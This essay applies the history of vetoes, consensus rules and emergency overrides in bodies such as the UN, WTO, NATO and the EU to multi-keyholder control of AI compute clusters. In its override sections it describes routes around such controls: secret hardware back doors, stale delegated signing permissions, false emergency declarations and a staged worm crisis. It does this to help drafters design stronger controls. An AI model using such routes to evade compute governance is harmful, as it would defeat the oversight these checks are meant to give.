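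The result is fragile because it loses statistical significance if the calculation doesn't account for events that affected every organization in the same year, such as the financial crisis, or for lasting differences between organizations. Majority voting also seems to help quickly only where it is already common. Output rose soon after the African Union extended majority voting in 2004, but the estimates imply an initial fall for a consensus-based body such as the Arab Maghreb Union, which made a similar change in 1991. The estimated initial effect changes from negative to positive at a pooling score of about 0.36, which most of the sample never reached.

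Giving more authority to an independent international body was associated with lower output, possibly because governments then spend time supervising it. A formal role for outsiders such as scientists, companies and campaign groups helped only where majority voting was common. A large increase in their access was associated with a 0.17 fall in the long-term index at the lowest level of pooling and a 0.24 rise at the highest. A drafter therefore has little reason to expect that attaching expert advisers to a 5-of-5 cluster will speed up approvals.

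Both indices count decisions regardless of quality. An organization that used a veto to stop a disastrous proposal would score lower than one that adopted it. For a cluster, such an index would measure something close to liveness but not safety.

### States choose their own rules

States choose the voting rules of the organizations they create, so differences between consensus-based organizations and others may not be due to the rules. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) studies how states make this choice, using the founding rules of 266 organizations created between 1944 and 2005. About 44% used majority voting with equal votes, 18% used weighted votes, and 35% required unanimity or consensus.

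The choice depends heavily on the subject. Blake and Payton estimated how much each feature of a new organization changes the probability of a given rule:

| Feature of the organization | Rule it makes more likely | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | +48 percentage points |
| Deals with economics, but is not a bank or commodity body | Unanimity | +36 points |
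| Is a bank or fund | Weighted votes | +76 points |
| Regulates one commodity, such as oil | Weighted votes | +30 points |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted votes | +8 points |

The probability of unanimity also falls as the number of founders grows. For an organization with none of these features, it is about 50% with five founders, 25% with fifteen and close to zero above forty.

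States keep a veto where the stakes are highest and they trust each other least. Organizations with vetoes would probably make fewer decisions under any rule, so the veto probably doesn't explain all of the difference in output between them and organizations without one. Comparing each organization with its own past removes lasting differences, but governments may give up their vetoes just as they begin to agree, in which case output would have risen anyway. Agreement can raise output even when the rules stay the same, as it did in the UN Security Council in the 1990s, when the great powers vetoed fewer drafts after the Cold War.

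Members' politics may also influence both an organization's decision rule and its output. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that the mix of democracies and autocracies in an organization is related to its design, but only in general-purpose organizations.

The formal decision rule can also differ from the one used in practice. *Decision-Making in International Organizations* (Gould, 2016) coded 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making, which Gould regards as a move towards greater opacity. An objection blocks a consensus decision if no vote can follow, but consensus works differently where members can fall back on a vote. Blake and Payton note that the board of the International Monetary Fund usually decides by consensus because everybody can work out who would win a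 vote. A member who would lose has little to gain by objecting.

An agreement on AI compute would probably have few founding members, including major powers, and would cover a subject close to national security. This evidence suggests that its drafters should expect demands for a veto, and they need to know how a veto stops an institution from working.

### The mission that expired

A substantive Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen members and no vote against it from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). One permanent member can therefore block a resolution, and so can any seven members who decline to support it. A permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto, so the Council already uses a version of the rule that Bouton and colleagues studied, in which a member can withhold consent without vetoing.

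Both kinds of blockage occurred on 30 October 2026, the day before the mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara was due to end. The mission had monitored a ceasefire there since 1991 and was supposed to help prepare a referendum. The United States proposed to close this peacekeeping mission in April 2027, replace it with a political one and endorse autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* (The Rio Times) reports that eleven members voted for this draft and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft, which only extended the mission for a year, got three votes, with eleven abstentions and one vote against. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) explains that the United States did not need its veto.

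Either draft would have kept the mission going for at least six more months. It ended because its mandate needed a renewal and the members could not agree on the terms. A system that locks down chips when its rules expire has the same problem. The default also favored Morocco, which rules most of the territory. Morocco declared the UN process suspended and said the subject should leave the Council's agenda. The Polisario Front, which wants a vote on independence, thanked Russia for the veto but lost the mission that was meant to prepare that vote.

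One of the UN's two ways to respond to a veto is a debate in the General Assembly, where every member has one vote. Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of each veto. It met on 1 October to debate a veto over Iran, and its president scheduled a session on Western Sahara for 10 November. These debates make the vetoing state explain itself but leave the veto in force. According to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), the Assembly's president conceded that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective" action by the Security Council.

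The older route is the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the Assembly adopted in 1950 after Soviet vetoes over Korea. If a veto prevents the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force in some cases. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session. The Council's vote to call one counts as procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

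The General Assembly route around a Security Council veto worked best over Suez in 1956. After Britain and France, which took part in the fighting in Egypt, vetoed a call to end it, the Assembly demanded a ceasefire and set up the first armed UN peacekeeping force. Egypt agreed to let the force in, and American financial pressure did much to make Britain comply. In 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not. The Assembly can recommend measures against a state, but it cannot impose binding sanctions or order anyone to fight.

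A cluster with a similar appeal procedure would have the same gap. Suppose a regulator blocks the hospitals' heart-scan job and an assembly of a hundred user groups votes overwhelmingly to let it run. The vote may embarrass the regulator, but the chips still won't run the job without the regulator's signature. If the chips accepted the assembly's vote in place of that signature, the assembly would be another keyholder.

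### The agenda nobody can open

In the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, a veto can stop negotiations before they begin. The Conference takes every decision by consensus, including those on its agenda and programme of work, and it must adopt a new programme every year.

The Conference on Disarmament last negotiated a treaty in 1996, the ban on nuclear tests. India blocked the Conference from adopting the text, so Australia got around the veto by taking it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not, so each of these can still block it.

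In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament agreed a programme that included talks on banning the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Pakistan then blocked the practical arrangements for starting the talks. The programme lapsed when the session ended, and in 2010 Pakistan refused to agree to another one. It had a substantive objection, since a ban on new production would have preserved what it saw as India's advantage in existing stocks. But because the talks never began, nobody learned whether a treaty could have dealt with that concern.

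Blocking an agenda is politically easier than blocking a result, because a member can always say that the time is not yet right instead of rejecting a finished text that 64 other members support. A keyholder on a compute cluster could likewise block a job without ever refusing it, by rejecting the testing standard, the reviewers or the meeting date.

To prevent this, every complete request should enter review automatically, and any one keyholder should be able to put a subject on the agenda. A review should stay open until it produces an answer. These rules don't take away anyone's right to refuse the job itself, so even states that insist on a veto might accept them.

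States can also negotiate outside the Conference. Governments agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Negotiating elsewhere lets willing states avoid the veto, but the resulting treaty doesn't bind states that refuse to join. This works poorly when those states own the weapons or the largest compute clusters.

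### Courts without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has one of the strongest defences against a veto, but a weakness elsewhere in its rules made that defence almost useless. WTO members decide by consensus, which exists if no member present formally objects. Under the trade rules before 1995, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling by objecting to it.

The WTO's founders reversed the default for rulings. When a panel of experts finds that a state has broken the rules, its report takes effect unless all members agree to reject it or somebody appeals. The winner would have to agree to reject its own victory, so in practice every report passes. The same reverse consensus applied to reports of the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard appeals in groups of three.

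But appointing the judges still required an ordinary consensus. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and from 2017 it blocked the process for filling vacancies. It argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, missed their deadlines and treated their own past decisions as binding precedent. The body shrank as the judges' four-year terms ran out. On 11 December 2019 it had one judge left, and it needed three to hear a case. A large majority of WTO members has repeatedly proposed filling the seats, and by mid-2025 the United States had blocked the proposal more than 80 times.

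Because the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has no judges, a state that loses a dispute has regained the veto that reverse consensus took away in 1995. A panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the losing state can block the report by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Indonesia did this in December 2022, eight days after a panel found that its ban on exporting nickel ore broke trade rules.

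In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and other WTO members set up an interim arrangement for appeals among themselves. It relies on an existing WTO clause that lets the parties to a dispute agree to arbitration. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each case, and their award binds both sides without a vote of the whole membership. The first award, in December 2022, settled a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. Japan and the United Kingdom joined later, but the United States and India have stayed out, so the arrangement cannot be used in disputes with them unless they agree.

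The independent panel suggested in the previous section could overrule an unjustified refusal. But if all five keyholders must agree on its members, any one of them can disable it by blocking new appointments when the members' terms end. The same applies to the auditor who certifies requests and the engineer who replaces broken signing devices. Drafters should therefore list every post the voting rule depends on and say what happens if it becomes vacant.

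One solution is to let office-holders stay until the parties appoint successors. This keeps the institution working but gives a keyholder who likes the present auditor a reason to block every replacement. Choosing successors at random from a list that all parties approved at the start avoids both vacancies and this incentive until the list runs out. A list of twenty names would last ten years at two appointments a year.

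### A committee without France

NATO also works by consensus, but it often uses a written "silence procedure". The secretary general circulates a draft decision with a deadline, and the draft passes unless a member objects in time. This solves the problem of the absent keyholder, because a member that doesn't reply has consented. Any member can still block the decision by objecting.

Early in 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the United States wanted NATO to plan for the defence of Turkey, which borders Iraq. George Robertson, the secretary general, put the proposal under a silence procedure, meaning it would pass unless a member objected by a deadline. On 10 February, France, Germany and Belgium objected, arguing that such planning would imply that war was inevitable while UN inspectors were still at work. Turkey then invoked Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which entitles a threatened ally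 to consultations.

Six days later the allies moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee. France had left NATO's joint military command in 1966 and had no seat there, so it could not object. The others still had to win over Germany and Belgium, which were on the committee, partly with a statement supporting the UN's efforts. The committee then approved the planning, and NATO sent surveillance aircraft and missile defences to Turkey.

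Changing the forum removed one of the three objectors. If Germany or Belgium had held out, the move would have failed. It was also possible only because, by historical accident, NATO already had a committee that France had chosen to leave decades earlier. France rejoined the joint command in 2009, and NATO abolished the committee in 2010. When Turkey blocked NATO's planning over Libya in March 2011, a case Blake and Payton describe, the allies had no such committee and had to bargain with Turkey.

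Keyholders cannot form a smaller committee to get around a veto unless the chips already accept that committee's signatures. If four of five keyholders could start a job without the fifth, the chips would have to accept four signatures from the beginning, and the rule would be 4-of-5 for everybody who knew about it. A drafter can still name a smaller group in advance for a particular purpose, such as renewing the licences of hospital systems. All parties would then see the exception before they sign, which France did not have the chance to do in 2003.

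### Sanctions that return by themselves

The "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a well-known attempt to prevent a veto from blocking action. The deal lifted UN sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the limits, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution to do so.

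The negotiators solved this by having the Security Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, not on whether to restore them. Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of a serious breach, which started a thirty-day period. If the Council did not adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted in that time, they returned automatically. Vetoing that resolution would therefore bring the sanctions back, and no veto could stop their return.

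In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to use the deal's snapback clause to restore UN sanctions. Nearly all the other Security Council members replied that it was no longer a participant and had no right to invoke the clause, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. The clause prevented any member from vetoing the return of sanctions, but it did not say who would settle a dispute over which countries could invoke it.

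France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were still in the deal, started the countdown on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the matter for six months also received four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of September, as the clause provided.

Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. In a General Assembly speech published by the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, Gholamhossein Darzi, a deputy head of Iran's UN mission, argued that the three European states had broken their commitments under the deal and so had no standing to use the clause. He also argued that the Council's failure to act in September 2025 could not make an invalid procedure valid, and that the resolution behind the deal expired permanently on 18 October 2025.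 The European states regard the sanctions as binding law.

The clause also covered only the sanctions. The panel of experts that monitors them needed an ordinary resolution for its mandate. When the United States proposed one in September 2026, eleven members voted for it and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The reversed default had restored the sanctions, but an ordinary veto still removed the means of monitoring them, much as at the WTO.

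A snapback clause for a cluster could restore an older, stricter set of chip rules thirty days after one keyholder reports a breach, unless four of the five vote to keep the current rules. A worried party could then act without the others' permission, but any keyholder could also threaten to trigger the clause in a tariff dispute. The agreement would have to say who may trigger it, what counts as a breach, and who decides disputed claims. The inspectors' mandate should last as long as the rules they check, so that nobody can veto it separately.

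### What changes when hardware enforces the decision

States can usually act outside a deadlocked organization. If NATO had never agreed to help Turkey, the Netherlands could have lent it missiles directly, and the Security Council's deadlock over Kosovo in 1999 did not stop NATO from bombing Yugoslavia. A party that wants to run a job on a cluster locked by its own chips has no such alternative, so a refusal does more damage than most diplomatic vetoes, and the refusing party can demand more for lifting it. A keyholder would therefore probably have more leverage than the record of international organizations suggests.

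This holds only if the locks cover nearly all the large clusters. If a third of the world's AI chips are outside the arrangement, a company with a blocked job can rent some of them. Paralysis would then push work towards unsupervised chips, just as deadlock in Geneva pushed treaty negotiations into talks without the major military powers. A slow approval process can weaken control of misuse even if every keyholder judges correctly.

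Enforcing rules through hardware also removes one of the main advantages of unanimity. International organizations usually cannot force members to comply, and Blake and Payton argue that unanimous decisions help because a state rarely breaks a rule that it could have vetoed. If chips enforce the rules, a majority decision would bind the minority almost as well as a unanimous one. That strengthens the case for majority rule once an arrangement exists. But it also makes governments warier of accepting majority rule in the first place, since a government that can ignore a vote it loses has less to fear than one whose data centres would shut down.

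Organizations also reinterpret their rules to avoid paralysis. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for a Council decision, but the Council came to accept decisions despite abstentions. A five-signature requirement enforced by chips can't be reinterpreted this way, so the drafter has to provide for abstentions in advance, for example through the signed no-veto statements that would accompany four approvals.

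The same rigidity would prevent uncertainty like that surrounding the Iran sanctions. Chips either accept a set of rules or reject it, and the keyholders can see which. The parties might still disagree about whether a keyholder had the right to sign, so a court or arbitrator has to be able to rule before the chips apply the change. The thirty-day clock gives it time.

International organizations also make decisions less often than a compute cluster would. A whaling commission that makes a dozen decisions a year can negotiate each one at length. A cluster that starts 400 jobs a year would need more than one decision every working day, so procedures that are merely slow for an international organization would stop the cluster entirely. The record of these organizations is a better guide to a cluster's rare decisions, such as changing the rules or admitting a keyholder, than to job approvals.

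### Decision rules in proposed AI agreements

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement between states from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It proposes an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Other powerful states could join later. The proposal limits how many parties must agree to a change, so that the rules can be changed quickly in response to new developments.

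In a council of two states, neither would let the other change the rules alone, so in practice each has a veto. Adding a third member would allow decisions by two votes out of three, but then the United States or China could be outvoted. Both would probably insist on keeping their vetoes, as the permanent members of the Security Council did.

The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at a given scale to become more capable over time as algorithms and data improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would after two years achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 today. If the two states could not agree on a lower limit, the existing one would stay in force and permit increasingly capable models. The agreement also restricts research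 on AI algorithms, which would slow this increase but probably not stop it.

A reversed default would suit this problem: the limits could fall by a fixed proportion each year unless both states agreed to keep them. Deadlock would then make the rules stricter, and the state that wanted more compute would have to argue for it. However, the rate would be a guess, and if it were too steep, the state that preferred strict limits could block every correction.

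*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) urges middle-sized economies to pool their chips, researchers and data, because none could afford to keep up with the United States and China alone. Members would share control through "collective governance" and have guaranteed access to the resulting models. If that access does not depend on a vote, it helps protect members against hold-up, since a member in a dispute would still have the models it had already helped to build.

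However, pooling compute creates vetoes outside the voting rules. The blueprint depends on five planned European sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each. A government that can cut power to a site on its territory can stop a training run there even after losing the vote. The blueprint warns against relying on computing in non-member states for similar reasons, but members pose this risk too. A project could reduce the risk by keeping copies of each run at two sites in different countries, with enough spare chips at each to finish the run.

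Weighted voting is a common compromise for expensive joint projects. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes a project in which the EU has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%, but many issues still require unanimity. The figures match ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France. With those weights, the EU cannot pass anything alone, and the others need nearly all their votes to outvote it. But the weights matter little if funding a decision requires unanimity, as with the EU's loan to Ukraine.

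## How an emergency override reopens the unilateral path

People who have seen a veto paralyse an organization often propose letting fewer members decide in a crisis. On a cluster, this is an emergency override. With a 3-of-5 override, the hospitals' defenders would not have had to wait over the holiday weekend.

Crises demand speed, so drafters add an emergency override that needs fewer signatures. The argument against it is that anyone planning a misuse can also read the agreement and will take the easier route, which only requires calling the job an emergency. The arrangement is then only as safe as the override and whatever catches false emergencies, because the ordinary rule stops only people who are unwilling to lie.

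### What an override does to the error rates

The five keyholders from the earlier error table each wrongly approve 10% of misuses, independently of one another. Under a 4-of-5 rule, 0.046% of misuses get through. If the parties add a 3-of-5 override that anyone can invoke, the share rises to 0.86%, about 19 times as much. If the agreement designates one keyholder to act alone in an emergency, 10% get through. If any of the five can act alone, a misuse is blocked only when all five refuse it, so 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, get through.

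An unchecked override in effect turns a 4-of-5 rule into a 3-of-5 rule, and the parties may not notice how much protection they have lost. If one misuse is as bad as 100,000 refused requests, the expected harm from mistakes is almost seven times as high under 3-of-5 as under 4-of-5.

A check on declarations brings the numbers down. Let c be the chance that somebody catches a false declaration before the job starts. A misuse with four approvals gets through by the ordinary route whatever the check finds. One with exactly three approvals, which happens 0.81% of the time, gets through only if the check fails. The total for a 3-of-5 override is therefore

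0.046% + (1 − c) × 0.81%

and the same reasoning gives the other rows below.

| Who can use the override | No check | Check catches 90% | Check catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three keyholders | 0.86% | 0.13% | 0.054% |
| One designated keyholder | 10% | 1.0% | 0.15% |
| Any one keyholder | 41% | 4.1% | 0.46% |

Suppose the parties will accept an override that doubles the misuse that gets through. A 3-of-5 override needs a check that catches about 94% of false declarations. The check must catch 99.5% if a single designated keyholder can invoke the override, and 99.9% if any keyholder can. It is hard to think of an institution that verifies emergencies that well.

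The table also overstates how well the check works, because it includes only false claims of emergency. An attacker can cause a real emergency by releasing a worm, wait for the keyholders to declare a crisis, and then submit a "patch" that is actually a better worm. An inspector checking whether the crisis is real will confirm that it is. People also make worse judgments in a hurry. If haste raises each keyholder's rate of wrong approvals from 10% to 20%, then 5.8% of misuses collect three signatures, about 126 times the ordinary rate.

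Most people who stretch the definition of an emergency will mean no harm. At 400 legitimate requests a year, a 4-of-5 approval rule would reject about 29 more than a 3-of-5 rule. Those jobs could run only if someone declared them emergencies, and each has a developer who is sure the refusal was a mistake. If misuse is as rare as assumed earlier, these jobs would outnumber the misuses that depend on the override by about 9,000 to 1. An official who reviews declarations could go a whole career without seeing a dangerous false declaration, and so would get little practice at recognising one.

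### Why leaving the override out may be worse

The opposing argument is that parties may bypass or quit an agreement that has no override. A government whose hospitals are failing will not accept being blocked because two keyholders are out of reach. It may order a chip company to leave a back door, quietly copy another party's key, or leave the arrangement. It may do so years before any crisis because it expects one. A secret bypass is worse than a written override, since one party can use it alone and the others don't know to check for it.

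Suppose the owner of a secret bypass judges jobs as well as any other keyholder and so lets through 10% of misuses. An unchecked 3-of-5 override, which adds 0.81 percentage points of misuse, is then worth having if it lowers the chance that somebody builds a bypass by more than roughly 8 percentage points. With a check that catches 90% of false declarations, the break-even point falls to about 0.8 points. Nobody can estimate the chance of a secret bypass that precisely, but a well-checked override looks worthwhile if the parties are at all likely to cheat, while an unchecked one needs a much stronger justification. These figures also understate the risk from a bypass, because its owner may have built it for a misuse.

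An override reassures only parties that expect to be able to use it. A state that fears having no allies in a crisis is little reassured by an override that requires two other signatures, and may build its back door anyway.

### The locks on nuclear missiles

Armed forces have long faced this choice with nuclear weapons. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want the weapons to always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never go off otherwise. A lock that needs a code from the president helps with "never", but a missile crew that cannot get the code after an attack on Washington cannot launch. For a cluster, "never" corresponds to safety and "always" to liveness in an extreme emergency.

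Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command had settled the dilemma by itself. Washington had required codes on the Minuteman missiles, but according to Blair, the command set the code to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977 because it feared a failed launch more than an unauthorised one. Blair wrote that the crews' checklist told them to confirm that the dials showed only zeros. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had pressed for the locks, supposedly learned this from Blair decades later. Around 2014, the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, and the dispute remains open.

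If Blair is right, this is the secret bypass that the opposite argument predicts. The people who bypassed the lock had physical access to it, and their commanders would have blamed them if a missile had failed to launch. The operator and host government of a compute cluster are in the same position.

The same pressure also produced an official override. Documents declassified decades later show that in the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. A cluster would rarely face an emergency that required a response within minutes, so the pressure to disable its locks should be weaker. That pressure could grow if AI systems came to run a country's defences against cyberattacks.

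### Two thefts

Cryptocurrency projects supply evidence of a different kind, because thieves test their approval rules all the time and much of the record is public.

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, and let holders of another token vote on changes to the system. Most changes went through a standard process. According to Halborn, a blockchain security company, an emergency function instead let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal after 24 hours. The security firm Sigma Prime points out that the 24 hours ran from the filing of the proposal, and that there was no delay between the vote and its execution.

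On 17 April 2022, an attacker who had filed two malicious proposals with the Beanstalk project took out a flash loan, which a borrower receives and repays within a single transaction. The loan bought enough voting power to pass the proposals, which emptied the project's funds before the loan fell due. Users lost about $77 million, according to the developers' own statement, Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). Halborn puts the total loss at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. The Paypers reported that the project's leaders admitted their vote counting did not guard against flash loans. An outside firm had finished its audit before they introduced the flaw.

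Keyholders on a cluster hold named keys, which nobody can borrow for a few seconds, so the attack on Beanstalk would not work there. But Beanstalk's emergency route failed even though it still required two thirds of the votes, because it left out the time in which people could have noticed something wrong. An emergency rule that keeps the four signatures but drops a ten-day review also creates an easier route, because those ten days give a fifth keyholder the chance to object and an analyst the chance to find forged test results.

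The second theft, from the Ronin bridge, used an exception that nobody called an emergency clause. The bridge moved money between Ethereum and the blockchain of an online game. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, nine computers called validators oversaw it, and five had to approve each withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them, and a separate organization, Axie DAO, ran a fifth. When a flood of transactions overwhelmed the system in November 2021, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. Halborn reports that this arrangement ended the following month but that nobody removed the permission from the software.

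On 23 March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis used the leftover permission to obtain the fifth signature. They took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in the digital currency USDC, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. Phantom Layer's *The Ronin Bridge and the Limits of Distributed Keys* values the theft at about $625 million. The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not make a large withdrawal.

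The 5-of-9 rule required a majority of the keys, but Sky Mavis held four, so it needed only one other party from the start and none after the delegation. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) reports that the company then planned to raise the number of validators to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. That helps only if different parties run them, since a company running eleven of 21 validators could still meet a majority threshold alone.

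A cluster's auditor could quietly let the operating company sign for it while the auditor's staff are travelling. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the operator would then have two signatures and need only two other parties, so three parties could do what used to take four. The officers who look after the internet's root key also handed over their credentials in 2020, but they did so publicly and to separate custodians.

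Both thefts fit the prediction that attackers look for the easiest route. But failed attempts to exploit emergency clauses go unreported, so these cases are a biased sample, and two examples are too few to estimate how often an override fails.

### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals show how well-meaning people can overuse an override. Hospital record systems usually limit staff to the files their role requires, but because care is unpredictable, an exception lets a doctor or nurse open a file outside the normal rules. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that used such exceptions extensively and found their use "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

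Checking that many exceptions afterwards is barely possible. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, concluded that a large hospital could not feasibly do a complete audit and that checking even a few percent of the entries would be a very large job.

Frequent use of emergency access does not prove abuse. Most of the staff were probably trying to treat patients, and the ordinary rules did not fit their work. The simulation predicted that staff would save much of the time they spent unlocking files if access instead followed from a recorded decision about the patient's care. Frequent emergencies on a cluster would also suggest that the ordinary threshold is too strict. A drafter who expects 29 emergencies a year from harmless jobs may want to consider 3-of-5 for those jobs from the start.

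Emergency overrides are much easier to audit on a cluster than in a large hospital, where staff open files constantly. With only a few dozen emergency declarations a year, a small team would have time to investigate each one. That advantage disappears if keyholders also sign short renewals, because weekly licences for 50 large customers would require 2,600 decisions a year, any of which somebody could call urgent.

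### Emergencies that governments declare themselves

Constitutions have long contained emergency overrides. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the risk in an ordinary year were 5%, for example, it would be about 8% in a year under a state of emergency.

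Lührmann and Rooney are cautious about causation, comparing a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make it worse. A coup attempt or a wave of terrorism might both weaken a democracy and bring on an emergency. A leader who already plans to dismantle the courts also has a reason to declare one. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), a later version, calls states of emergency "ideal tools to erode democratic institutions" because they keep up an appearance of legality. For someone drafting an override, this second explanation is as worrying as a direct effect, because it would mean that people with bad intentions seek out emergency powers, as the weakest-route argument implies.

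Leaders can also use emergency-like powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government has used formal emergency powers mainly in states run by the opposition, and has issued so many presidential orders by other means that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A check triggered only by a declared emergency would have missed those orders.

A 1977 U.S. law lets the president block or regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. President Trump declared two emergencies in 2025, over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs on imports from every trading partner. He raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% within a week of imposing it, and to 125% the next day. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, holding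 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

The majority ruled only on what an emergency allows, without deciding whether the emergencies were real. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts described how few checks limit a president's power to declare one. The government claimed that no court could review a declaration, and in practice Congress could end an emergency only with a veto-proof majority. Roberts quoted a 1952 opinion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 law were still in effect, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

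An override that is easy to declare and hard to end has the same weakness on a cluster. If three of five keyholders can declare an emergency that lasts until four vote to end it, those three can keep it going forever, and the other two cannot stop it.

The ruling came about a year after the first of the tariffs, which had raised over $130 billion by then, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The treasury can return money, but it can't undo a six-week training run that produced a weapon design, so a court of this kind adds little to c in the formula above, except by deterring a party that expects to lose. The administration also imposed replacement tariffs within hours under another law. As the argument predicts, closing one route moved the president to the next easiest, but the second law caps such tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days.

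### Getting round 27 signatures

The EU has the clearest recent case of governments using an emergency clause to get around a veto. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to the Russian central bank. Like a licence that expires, the freeze had to be renewed every six months, and all 27 governments had to agree. One refusal could have forced the EU to return the assets, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and Hungary or Slovakia seemed capable of refusing.

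On 12 December 2025 the Council, where the governments meet, replaced this arrangement using Article 122 of the EU's main treaty. This emergency provision allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the population). The Council adopted the measure nine days after it was proposed (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). The European Parliament, which normally shares in lawmaking, had no vote.

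The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) calls the freeze temporary but sets no end date. The freeze is due to end when Russia has stopped the war, paid reparations and ceased to threaten Europe's economy, and the Commission must review it every year, starting by 31 December 2026. Ending it requires a Commission proposal and a qualified majority. The regulation removed the veto that let one reluctant government release the assets, but it also lets a handful of states with more than 35% of the EU's population keep them frozen after all the others want to stop. The Commission can also keep them frozen by not proposing an end to the freeze.

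The Council defended the measure on economic grounds, arguing that returned money would pay for more war and more sabotage inside the EU. It noted that growth in the median member state had already fallen 1.9 percentage points short of forecasts, and stressed that the freeze was reversible. Kreilinger thinks this may have been a turning point at which the EU asserted itself abroad and confronted dissent at home, though he lists serious risks. The measure achieved its purpose, since no single government can now hand back €210 billion by refusing to sign.

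Critics answer that the emergency was a pretext, because the war was almost four years old and the assets had been frozen for most of that time. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still foreign policy, which requires unanimity under the treaties, whichever article the Council cites. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, another legal blog, calls the wider practice "integration through stealth" and warns that it undermines the certainty of EU law. Hungary sued in March 2026. Its lawyers argue that there was no sudden crisis and that Article 122 requires a time limit, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which also noted that Hungary's new government might drop the case. Russia's central bank has brought its own challenge.

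Oddly, the emergency route may be easier to challenge than the ordinary one. In September 2026 the EU's judges dismissed a different Hungarian case, about spending the income from the frozen assets on weapons, because foreign policy decisions of that kind lie outside their jurisdiction (Kyiv Independent, *Top EU court throws out Orban-era attempt to block funds for Ukraine*). The Council based the emergency measure on an economic article, which lets its opponents challenge it in court.

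The worry about precedent looks well founded. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly stated for the record that the decision should not become a model for avoiding unanimity. Three days after the vote, Chancellor Merz suggested using Article 122 again to lend the frozen money to Ukraine, but the leaders chose the €90 billion loan instead. The article is also being used more often. Kreilinger counts five regulations under it in the twelve years to 2022, then six in 2022 and 2023. Just Security, an American law journal, sees a parallel with the United States, where presidents have also relied more on emergency powers and met more resistance in politics and the courts.

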